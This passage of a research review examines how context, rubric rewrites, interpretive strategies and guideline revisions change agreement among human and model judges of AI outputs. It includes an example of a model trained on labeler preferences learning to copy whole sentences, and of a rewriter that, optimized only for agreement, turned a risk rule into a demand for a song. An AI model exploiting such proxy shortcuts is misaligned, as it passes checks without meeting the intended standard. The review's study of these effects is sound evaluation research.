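Much of the gain comes from panels that no longer split three ways. For GPT-4o and Gemini, three-way splits fell from 18 to 7, while unanimous verdicts rose only from 30 to 32. For Claude and Llama, however, unanimous verdicts rose from 18 to 29. Pooled agreement rose by 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 7.5 if the 300 comparisons are independent. Context probably helped people agree slightly more.

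Agreement between pairs of human judges rose from 44.6% to 50.4%, which is still low. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators who could also answer "about the same" agreed at a similar rate, 47.4%, which corresponds to a kappa of only 0.189.

For panels of five, chance agreement is 56% with three equally likely options and 69% with two. The difference matters because the model judges almost stopped calling ties once they saw the context. Ties won between 5.6% and 7.9% of their decided queries without context and less than 0.6% with it. If each model judge had called a tie one time in ten without context and otherwise flipped a coin, chance agreement would have been about 62%, so dropping ties would have added six points even if the judges had kept guessing. On that assumption, the panels' average agreement rose from about 16% of the way between chance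 and perfect agreement to about 29%. Agreement still improved, but by less than the raw gain of 8 to 11 points suggests.

Among people, by contrast, ties became more common in the majority verdicts for two of the three pairs, perhaps because neither response had been written for the user described in the context. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* shows a similar difference, with ties in 22% of human ratings but only 0.6% and 7.4% of its two model judges' verdicts.

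### Context or checklist?

The judges who saw the context also followed a different procedure. Human judges first marked whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer, then gave an overall preference. The model judges' instructions changed even more, from choosing the better response to checking each follow-up answer in turn and choosing the response that incorporated more of the constraints. Judges may well agree more about which response meets more of nine listed requirements than about which is better, regardless of who the user is. A control group with a checklist of general questions and no facts about the user would separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the context.

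Changing how a model judges may improve its labels more than telling it what the user wanted. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search with those of the people who wrote the search topics. For "hubble telescope achievements", a short description explains that the query is about what the telescope has achieved since its launch, and a longer narrative rules out documents that only discuss its shortcomings and repairs. Adding the description raised agreement (kappa) by 0.01 on average, and adding the narrative raised it by 0.06. Asking the model to score topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall label raised it by 0.21, although this added no information about the searcher.

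Thomas and colleagues also reworded their best prompt in 42 ways, intending to keep the task the same, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. Rewording a prompt can therefore change kappa more than adding the narrative does, so when a study compares only one prompt with context to one without, any difference may come from the wording.

The remaining evidence from Malaviya and colleagues has the same weakness. When the two responses met different numbers of constraints, human agreement was 82.42%, 79.43% and 82.05% for the three pairs with the responses fixed. These figures are 11 to 13 points above the human baseline. The paper reports gains of 9 to 15 points, but it subtracts a baseline identical to the model judges'. Even the comparison with the human baseline isn't like for like, because the subset leaves out many close calls, and people might have agreed on the easier comparisons without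 any context.

Judges also gave written reasons, which GPT-4o sorted into surface matters (such as style, tone and length) and content (such as relevance, correctness and fit with the context). Surface reasons became 5 to 7 points less common when judges had context. Part of this drop came from the experiment's design rather than from judges paying less attention to style, because judges without context couldn't give "fit with the context" as a reason, and the new prompt told model judges to mention the context in their explanations.

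Model judges may also treat every fact about a user as a requirement. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators marked about 20% of a user's known attributes as relevant to a request, while model judges marked 40% to 60%. A model judge that checks each response against nine background facts may agree with other models for a reason few people would share.

### Other tests with the same outputs

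A few months earlier, *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) had reported a cleaner test with human judges and no checklist. Crowdworkers judged the same 40 replies from conversations about movie recommendations, and only what they could see of the conversation varied. People, not an AI system, had written the replies. Three workers judged whether each reply was relevant to the request, and three judged how useful it was.

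| What judges saw besides the current exchange | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first statement of what they wanted | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |

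The user's own words worked best on both questions. GPT-4's description of the same need did not help at all, possibly because it was sometimes inaccurate. Inaccuracy is less of a problem for Malaviya and colleagues because their contexts describe invented users, so there is no real user to misrepresent. With only 40 replies, small differences between the rows may be noise.

More context could also create ambiguity. Sometimes the recommender repeated a movie that had already come up, and the user said in their next message, which judges of usefulness also saw, that they would watch it. Judges who saw only that exchange had no reason to object to the reply. The full conversation revealed the repetition, so judges who read it could call the reply either redundant or successful.

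Judges without context were also more lenient, because nothing they could see counted against a reply. Not knowing what the user wanted can therefore bias a whole panel in the same direction, and an agreement score won't reveal it. Judges who saw none of the earlier conversation agreed fairly well with each other about usefulness, as did judges who saw all of it, but the two groups' labels matched in only 14.63% of cases.

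*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining unfamiliar terms helps model judges. Thirteen judges classified user requests as safe or unsafe with no explanation, with a correct explanation, or, as a control that most of these studies lack, with an explanation belonging to another request. On 194 requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, correct explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a judge catches more unsafe requests and flags fewer safe ones.) Irrelevant explanations changed little, so the gain came from the content of the explanations, not the extra text. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, correct explanations brought no consistent gain. Alloula and colleagues think most judges already knew the regional terms, in which case the explanations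 gave them nothing new.

Some facts about the user change the verdict. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a user with a given profile. The scoring rules stayed the same and the instructions barely changed. Identical advice scored 5 for the generic user, 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, and 3 for highly vulnerable users, such as people with heavy debts, a chronic illness and little support. However, a single model gave all the ratings, and the researchers did not formally validate them against human judgments.

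The swings can be much larger. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), model judges compared answers to ordinary coding problems on behalf of four kinds of user. On the same problems, GPT-5.1's win rate against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was 3% when the judges had a beginner in mind and 91% when they had an advanced programmer in mind. (Both models were also among the judges.) The choice of user can therefore determine which model wins, and according to *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), for either of two responses, models can readily invent a user who would prefer it.

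Telling judges about the user may not settle every dispute. Itzhak and colleagues point out that people with similar criteria may still interpret or weigh them differently, and so prefer different responses even when both are correct. Two judges told that the user is a "beginner" may likewise picture that user differently.

### Comparing judges with the people who asked

Studies with invented users can test whether context makes judges agree, but not whether it brings them closer to what a real user wanted. Research on search engines tests this more directly by comparing how people who wrote a query and outsiders judge its results.

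Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors supplied from their own Google histories. For each query in an experiment, its owner and five random assessors from the same pool compared two sets of ten results, with no sign of whose query it was. In five experiments, the researchers made one set by worsening Google's ranking, so the other was known to be better on average. They scored a preference for the better set as +1, no preference as 0 and a preference for the worse set as −1.

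Owners did better in all five, significantly so in three, but the differences in mean score were only 0.003 to 0.049. The effect is easier to see in the number of assessors needed to show that the better set was better:

| How the worse set differed | Owners needed | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's results 42–50 in place of 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two higher results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
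| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| Result 21 inserted in fifth place among results 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

In three of these experiments, the better set was Google's actual top ten, which owners might have remembered from their original search. In the first experiment, neither set resembled what owners had seen, but they still did significantly better.

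A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Outsiders disliked the new results, while owners were roughly neutral, as was the data from live users. The paper gives no details of the change, but the result suggests that outsiders can share a mistaken idea of what users want.

A query's owner knows everything that a written context could tell an outsider about it, and often knows more about the subject. The owners' small advantage over outsiders is therefore a rough upper limit on how much telling outsiders the intent could help for queries like these. The limit is probably higher for requests to chatbots, since advice about money or health depends more on who is asking. Chouldechova and Mease tested search results that were the same for everybody, and expected ownership to matter more once search engines personalized them.

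At Microsoft's search engine Bing, Thomas and colleagues compared labels from several groups of judges with labels from real searchers. The best crowdworkers were 19% more accurate than typical crowdworkers, employees were 24% more accurate, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate. The researchers had chosen GPT-4's prompt because the labels it produced matched the searchers' own. Checking a method of judging against a modest number of real users may be more useful than writing a longer description of an imagined user.

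Model judges do not always make good use of real information about users. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), users said what they liked and disliked in personalized research reports. Four model judges given the same context as the users predicted the users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer.

The comparison in *PersEvalBench* (2026) is more mixed. Given the full user history, two human annotators caught 94.4% of the responses that failed to use relevant facts about the user, while the best model judge, Kimi K2.5, caught 63.9%. The annotators were worse at spotting responses that used too much personal information, catching 56.3% while Kimi caught 70.0%. But Kimi wrongly flagged 26% of good responses, while the annotators wrongly flagged 5.5%.

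The user's own verdict isn't a perfect reference either, since the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat almost a third of their preferences.

User feedback can also reveal errors that have nothing to do with intent. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted flaws in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the flaw, a judge that had not seen the complaint preferred that revision 54.6% of the time if the revising model was strong and 80.9% of the time if it was weaker. With real complaints, the rates were 34% and 54%, but the labels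 for which revision had fixed the problem were much less reliable (a kappa of 0.24 with human checks, against 0.81 for the planted flaws).

A judge can see that a command deletes the wrong accounts without being told what the user wanted. If the judge changes its verdict after reading a complaint about that error, it has corrected a mistake rather than resolved an ambiguity. Re-judging studies should therefore separate facts about what the user wanted from hints about what is wrong with a response, because both can reduce disagreement.

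## Rewriting rules and rubrics to reduce disagreement

Telling judges about the user does not change the rubric. If judges disagree about what "well supported" requires, the clarification has to change that criterion, or at least how they interpret it.

### What an edit can change

Suppose a rubric for research summaries includes the criterion "The summary is clear and well supported, and not too long." An editor could make this criterion more explicit in several ways.

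| Kind of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Well supported" becomes "every factual claim has a source" |
| Examples | The rubric shows one summary that passes and one that fails, with reasons |
| Threshold | "Not too long" becomes "at most 200 words" |
| Exception | Common knowledge needs no source |
| Splitting | Judges give separate verdicts on clarity, support and length |
| Instruction on interpretation | Judges apply the literal wording, even if the result seems to defeat its purpose |

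An editor can also change the form of the judges' answers. *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), supports yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories, each with adjustable weights. The form affects agreement because judges have more ways to differ when choosing among five levels than between two.

The right edit depends on what is wrong with the rubric. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three experts criticize 85 rubrics from five sources and sorted the faults into eight kinds. Three of these make verdicts hard to reproduce. A rubric may use a subjective term such as "clear" without defining it, bundle several requirements into one score, or tell judges to check facts without giving them anything to check against. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the list to medical benchmarks, treats these three as faults of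 individual criteria, so an editor can fix them one criterion at a time.

The other kinds of fault are grading the wrong thing or being too rigid, omitting a requirement, being easy to game, failing to separate good responses from bad ones, and scoring the same thing twice. Judges can agree perfectly while using a rubric with any of these faults. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a rubric for a haiku about winter awards points for academic citations, which any judge could count without trouble.

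Making a rubric less subjective can make it too rigid. For example, a 200-word limit settles disagreements about length but also fails an excellent 210-word summary. The experts found unanchored subjective terms in 53% of human-written rubrics and 87% of model-written ones, but they judged 63% of the human-written rubrics misaligned or too rigid, compared with 20% of the model-written ones. These percentages are consistent with samples as small as 19 and 30 rubrics.

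Qi and colleagues found little sign that vague rubrics make judges disagree. Four model judges used each of 48 rubrics to compare pairs of responses. The researchers then tested whether the judges' rate of agreement could identify the rubrics that experts had called subjective. The agreement rate scored 0.547, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models may share an understanding of words like "clear", or their disagreements may come mostly from hard comparisons. In either case, an edit that seems to improve a rubric may not change agreement, so it needs testing.

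### Searching for wording that readers agree on

He and colleagues, whose 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution appeared earlier, automated the whole process of rewriting and testing. They measure disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts on each conversation, and look for the rule text that solves

C* = arg min over C of [ max over s of D_C(s) + λΩ(C) ]

Here C is a candidate text, s is a conversation, and D_C(s) is the entropy of the verdicts when judges apply C to s. Ω(C) is a penalty on undesirable texts, such as those that depart far from the original, and λ sets its weight. The best text therefore has the lowest entropy on its most disputed conversation, after allowing for the penalty. In practice, the researchers averaged entropy over a sample of difficult conversations instead of using only the most disputed one.

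The verdicts came from a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which simulated twelve readers by judging each conversation under twelve different instructions on how to interpret the rule. Two of the instructions represent general theories of legal interpretation (textualism and purposivism), and the other ten are narrower principles that courts use to read statutes.

| Strategy | What the judge should do |
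|---|---|
| Narrow | Apply the plain words without guessing at their purpose |
| Broad | Serve the rule's purpose, even against its literal text |
| Ordinary meaning | Give words their everyday sense unless the context is technical |
| Omitted case | Treat anything the rule does not address as outside it |
| General terms | Apply general words broadly |
| Negative implication | Treat a list as complete |
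| Grammar-based | Follow the structure of the sentence |
| Whole principle | Read the rule as a coherent whole |
| Consistent usage | Give a repeated term the same meaning throughout |
| Surplus meaning | Assume that every word adds something |
| Harmonization | Read the parts so that they are compatible |
| Specific over general | Let specific wording override general wording |

The researchers applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept the five rules with the highest entropy. For each of these rules, they then found conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, which means at least four of the twelve readers were in the minority. They used these conversations to develop the rewrites and set aside 5,000 others for the final test.

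Two automatic rewriters use a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to revise the rules. The first is prompted with a rule and three disputed conversations and writes ten revisions of the rule. The judge applies each revision to 100 difficult conversations, 20 for each of the five rules, and the revision with the lowest average entropy becomes the starting point for the next round. The process stops after ten rounds, or sooner if a round lowers entropy by less than 0.01. The rewriter is told to preserve the rule's core intent, but revisions are selected on entropy alone.

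The second rewriter learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Its reward is

r = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

where edit distance runs from 0 for an unchanged text to 1 for a completely different one. This is the only place where the experiment penalizes edits, and the penalty is mild. Suppose a rule has an average entropy of 0.9 on the difficult conversations. Leaving it alone earns 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. Replacing every character with a text that nobody disputes earns 0.8. The penalty also counts characters, not changes of meaning, so turning "must" into "must not" costs very little.

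The best revisions lowered entropy sharply on the 5,000 test conversations. The table shortens the wording of some rules.

| Original rule: a response must… | Entropy | Revised rule: a response must… | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
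| respect freedom of thought, expression, religion and so on | 0.317 | not contain content that violates it | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.016 |

Average entropy for the five rules fell from 0.335 to 0.045 after the rewrite. The researchers had picked the most disputed rules, but regression to the mean can't explain the drop, because the original rules' average entropy didn't fall between the sample used to pick them (0.310) and the test conversations (0.335). Retest variation is also an unlikely cause, because the judge ran without random sampling.

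Seven people then checked whether each revision kept the original meaning, scoring it +1 if it mostly did, −1 if the meaning had changed significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. All five revisions in the table came from a reinforcement-learning rewriter trained on all five rules together, and a majority accepted each one. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for the two rules about risks to humanity to 0.43 for the torture rule, where one or two of the seven saw a significant change.

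The prompt-based rewriter did much worse, with majority approval for only one of its five revisions. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which scored −0.86. He et al. explain that this rewriter sometimes tailored a rule to the examples it had seen. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so a search for agreement also needs some check that the revised rule keeps its original meaning.

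### How a rule becomes easy to agree on

Suppose readers must judge whether a response that gives a pasta recipe "discourages and opposes" torture. A literal reader would say no because the recipe never mentions torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would say yes because the recipe does nothing the rule was meant to prevent. Under the revised rule, both would pass the recipe because it neither promotes nor condones torture.

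The revision therefore settles a real ambiguity, but it does so by asking for less. He and colleagues themselves point out that one wording requires an explicit denunciation while the other only forbids approval. (Their discussion swaps the original and the revision, but their list of rules has them in the order given here.)

The test conversations are a random sample of what people ask chatbots, so presumably few of them involve torture or slavery. The fall in entropy may mostly mean that readers now agree about responses where the rule is irrelevant. They might disagree as much as before about a novelist's sympathetic portrait of a torturer, but such cases are too rare to affect the average much. A better test would add conversations in which the rule matters and report their entropy separately.

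Entropy would also be close to zero if judges passed every response or failed every response, and either way the rule would be useless for choosing between responses. A judge who applies the last revised rule literally could fail almost every ordinary response, because a recipe, for example, does not "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity". Pass rates before and after the revision would show whether this happened.

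Another weakness is that all twelve readers are the same model under different prompts, and their disagreements don't match those between different models. When five different models judged the same conversations without any interpretive instruction, at least one dissented in 94% of conversations for the rule on equality and discrimination. Under the twelve prompts, the same rule was the most stable of all 56, with an entropy of at most 0.029. The rules on torture and on freedom of thought were among the five that most divided the twelve readers, but among those the five models disputed least, with a dissent in only 24% and 21% of conversations respectively.

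A rewriter that learns from the twelve readers therefore addresses a different problem from disagreement between models. He and colleagues' experiment shows that new wording can make one model's verdicts less sensitive to how the model is told to interpret a rule. They leave rewriting rules for several judge models to future work, and the experiment does not show whether people would also agree more.

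### Telling different models how to interpret a rule

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues kept the wording of the rules fixed and tested five different models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All five judged the 5,000 test conversations without guidance, then again under each of the twelve strategies, with every model following the same strategy at once. The experiment used the five rules that these models had disagreed on most, none of which were in the rewriting experiment.

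| A response must… | Entropy, no guidance | Lowest entropy with a strategy | Highest entropy with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognize a right to equality and protection from discrimination | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| be flexible and clearly prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
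| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Shared instructions usually helped, but far less than rewriting had helped the twelve readers. The best strategy also varied by rule. "Negative implication" worked best for the rules on equality and human control but did almost nothing for the rule on caution. Someone with a new rule would have to test several strategies to find a good one.

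Limiting judges to fewer interpretations can increase entropy, although He and colleagues say that in theory it cannot. If eleven of twelve readers pass a response and one fails it, the entropy is 0.41 bits. If only the dissenter and one of the others remain, they split evenly and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Entropy rose under two strategies, "broad" and "omitted case", for the rule on human control.

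A more serious problem is that the experiment had no placebo, although one strategy comes close. Under "consistent usage", judges give a repeated term the same meaning throughout, which helps little with a one-sentence rule that repeats no important term. Yet this strategy lowered average entropy across the five rules from 0.67 to 0.58, as much as the average strategy did. Unlike the baseline prompt, every strategy prompt also included a warning that rules contain ambiguities which judges must resolve. Much of the improvement may therefore come from that warning, or from the longer prompt, rather than from any particular method of interpretation.

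Strategies can also create disagreement where judges had agreed. For the rule on humanity's benefit, He and colleagues found that eleven of the twelve strategies raised entropy on undisputed conversations by more, on average, than they lowered it on disputed ones. Overall entropy still fell because the models had disagreed on about 86% of the conversations. The same strategies could increase overall entropy for a rule that judges rarely dispute.

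### Examples, context and separate questions

The experiments so far measure whether models agree with one another. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing a rubric brings model judges closer to people. The human scores came from existing datasets, so only the models received the edited rubrics. Higher agreement therefore means that the models better match people who read the original instructions. The study can't show whether the same edits would help people agree with one another.

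The researchers used student essays from three assignments, which trained raters had scored on criteria such as content and word choice. They also used 250 responses by language models to detailed instructions. Three experts gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it had followed each part of the instructions. The model judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

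Agreement here is measured with Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges rank the same items. It is 1 if they order every pair of items the same way, 0 if their rankings are unrelated, and −1 if their rankings are opposite. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the judges order 75% of pairs the same way. Two judges can have a tau of 1 even if one is stricter by the same amount on every essay.

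Each model judged the separate criteria in three ways: all in one prompt, in one call per criterion, and in one call per criterion with extra context and three scored examples (high, medium and low). The table shows how well the models agreed with people on two of the thirteen essay criteria and on the instruction-following questions.

| Task | Judge | All in one prompt | Separate calls | Separate calls with context and examples |
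|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice, first assignment | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| | Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Content, third assignment | GPT-4o | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.676 |
| | Llama | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| | Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

GPT-4o's agreement on word choice rose from 0.439 to 0.554, and nearly all of the gain came from the context and examples. Compared with separate calls alone, adding them significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all thirteen essay criteria. For Llama, it helped significantly on two, hurt on three and made no clear difference on the other eight. The study always added context and examples together, so it can't say which of them did the work. (Examples can also bias a judge toward whatever they happen to show.)

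More examples did not always improve agreement. The overall essay rubrics originally came with 10 to 18 scored examples, which Huynh and colleagues tried cutting to three. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the first assignment but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. They note that the examples for the first assignment explained their scores, while those for the third did not. Removing explained examples may therefore reduce agreement more than removing examples that only give a score.

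Scoring each criterion in a separate call significantly improved Llama's agreement with people on eleven of the thirteen essay criteria. GPT-4o's results were less consistent, with significant improvements on six criteria and significant declines on four. One reason to separate the criteria is that a low score on the first may otherwise influence the judge's scores on the rest.

The instruction-following task shows the largest effect. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 when it gave one overall score, but only 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions in one prompt and the researchers used the share of yes answers as its score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models leaned heavily toward "yes" when they answered many questions together, and because using the share of yes answers gives every part of the instruction equal weight.

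The second cause can explain only a small part of the gap, because separate calls also count every answer equally, yet they reached 0.464, which removes about 80% of the difference. The comparison is slightly inexact because the overall scores are compared with people's overall scores, and the yes-or-no answers with people's yes-or-no answers. Still, breaking the instruction into parts seems to account for little of the gap, and most of it came from asking about all the parts at once.

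### When a plain rubric works better

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organization RAND, tested several more elaborate ways to give a model judge a rubric. They measured the judge's error against expert scores instead of agreement between judges. An error of 0.10 means that the judge was off by a tenth of the scale on average. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

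| Task | Original rubric | Rubric split into parts | Rubric rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 |
| Whether a response complied with a harmful request | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 |
| Biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 |
| Using software to order DNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 |

For the first two tasks, a model split the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. For the other two, the judge checked each item on an expert's list in a separate call. Neither method improved on the original rubric for GPT-4.1, and the split rubric more than doubled the error on harmful requests.

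The relevant comparison here is the one in the table, where the same model uses different versions of the rubric. The report's headline finding is that the plain rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure compares stronger models with weaker ones, all using the plain rubric. It therefore reflects differences between the models more than the effect of the rubric.

Smaller models sometimes benefited from separate items. On the biology questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.175 to 0.148. Dev and colleagues think that small models, unlike larger ones, may struggle to apply many criteria in one prompt. All five models they tested are now old, so current judges may need a split rubric even less.

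The source of the added detail may explain why rewritten rubrics did poorly while Huynh and colleagues got gains from adding context and examples. Their three examples included human scores, which added new information about how people judge. At RAND, a model expanded the rubric using the original text and a sample of questions. This could make the instructions longer and more specific, but the added detail was a guess at what the experts would want.

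On the harmful requests, the rewritten rubric may even have made the judges agree more with one another. Four of the five models had errors of 0.436 or 0.437, whereas their errors with the original rubric ranged from 0.098 to 0.146. Errors this similar would be surprising if the models were making different mistakes. A likelier explanation is that the new rubric led all four to give nearly every response the same score, in which case they would agree almost perfectly but be much further from the experts.

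## Revising guidelines while people label training data

Developers who pay people to label training data usually revise the guidelines while the work is under way. Any ambiguity that nobody notices affects the labels, and therefore the reward model trained on them.

### The revision loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes this process at OpenAI, where labelers compared pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers first made many comparisons themselves, then hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements and drafted instructions. New labelers practiced on a shared set, and for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. During the main labeling, most comparisons went to one person, but 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers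 could show labelers where they had disagreed. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, during office hours and on video calls.

A full version of the loop has six steps:

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot batch | Common cases that the draft doesn't cover | Rare cases |
| Overlapping labels | Which outputs divide labelers | Why they disagree, or mistakes they share |
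| Review of disagreements | Whether labelers read a rule differently or missed a detail | Whether a written rule would work as well as the discussion |
| New rule or example | What the developer has decided | Whether labelers will apply it alike |
| Relabeling | How many verdicts change | How many would have changed anyway, unless there is a control group |
| Release | How consistent the published labels are | How consistent the labelers were, if the developer removed disputed labels |

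Pilots miss many of the questions that draft guidelines leave open. Suppose 1% of outputs raise one such question, and two labelers disagree on half of those outputs. A pilot in which two labelers judge each of 100 outputs has a 61% chance of showing no disagreement about that question. In a dataset the size of Stiennon and colleagues', with about 65,000 comparisons, the same question would come up about 650 times.

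The review step can look more effective than it is. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of them may have noticed a detail they had missed, and others may have given in. The 95% figure covers only discussed comparisons, so it doesn't measure whether writing down a rule afterward would help anyone judge new ones.

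New rules can also leave new gaps. When the same labelers rated summaries on seven-point scales, the instructions described what deserved a 1, a 4 and a 7. The accuracy scale also had a rule in parentheses that capped a summary at 5 if it contained any unsupported statement, however small. The rule looks like it was added later to settle how to score small errors, but it left no obvious use for a 6. The scale also included a note for anyone confused about when to give that score.

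### Mixing labels from different versions

Relabeling costs money, so teams may be tempted to keep the old labels and add new ones. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model on all the labels they had collected by then, even though their procedures had become more rigorous over time.

Pooling labels made under different guideline versions can hide a conflict between the versions. Suppose the first version favors complete answers and a later one favors short answers. Given a long, complete answer and a short one, 90% of labelers choose the long answer under the old version, and 90% choose the short one under the new version. Two labelers who use the same version agree 82% of the time, so the developer will report 82% agreement if all overlapping labels come from the same batch. But labels from different versions agree only 18% of the time, and if each version supplied half of the labels,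 the reward model is trained on an even split and learns no preference. To find such conflicts, the developer has to store the guideline version with each label and have some old outputs relabeled under the new version.

Stiennon and colleagues checked for "labeler drift", a gradual change in labelers' criteria. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model, and the researchers tracked how often labelers preferred one to the other. The rate stayed about constant. This check would catch a general shift in taste, but it would miss a rule change that affects few comparisons or changes equal numbers of verdicts in each direction.

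Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report several such changes in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They amended confusing or inconsistent instructions. They also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to speculate about how someone might use it, and relied on narrower questions, such as whether it contained violent content. Because the questions changed during the project, some prompts lack answers to some of them. These gaps are easier to spot than scores given under an older meaning of "helpful", which look like any other score.

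One of their revisions changed the standard rather than clarifying it. Labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Someone who followed both sets of instructions perfectly would have reversed some verdicts, so pooling the two sets of labels would have mixed two standards.

The final instructions still left much to the labeler's judgment. Labelers should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output, unless the other is "much more helpful", only "slightly less" truthful or harmless, and the stakes are not high. For borderline cases, they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the answer depends partly on their own preferences. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what to do. Yet the labelers who produced the training data agreed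 with one another only 72.6% of the time, even though they could skip very unclear requests. Because people can find instructions clear and still apply them differently, a developer needs to have several people label the same outputs, as well as collect labelers' questions.

### Agreement in early RLHF projects

OpenAI's close contact with labelers was a response to an earlier project. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four texts, and explained the task through brief instructions and a set of example comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with labelers only 38% of the time when choosing the most positive continuation of a story, and 46% when choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. (An appendix gives these two figures for pairs of labelers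 instead, and puts agreement between researchers and labelers at 44% and 38%.)

The instructions told labelers to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, since that is a quick way to check accuracy. The model trained on their judgments learned to copy whole sentences, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. A rule about copying might have helped, although labelers in a hurry could have found another shortcut.

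In the next project, agreement on Reddit summaries was much higher:

| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% or 46% | 77% |

This comparison does not isolate the effect of closer contact, because labelers chose between two summaries in one case and among four in the other, and different models wrote the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also kept only labelers who agreed with them often enough in training, and later dismissed the weakest, so selection may explain part of the increase. The 77% comes from comparisons between summaries by a single model, and they estimate 73% for the training data as a whole. Taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% without any change to the instructions.

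Ziegler and colleagues also suggest changing the labeling task instead of adding rules. Labelers could describe or correct a summary's faults rather than choose the best summary. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still accept that each has found a real one.

### When clarification and filtering happen together

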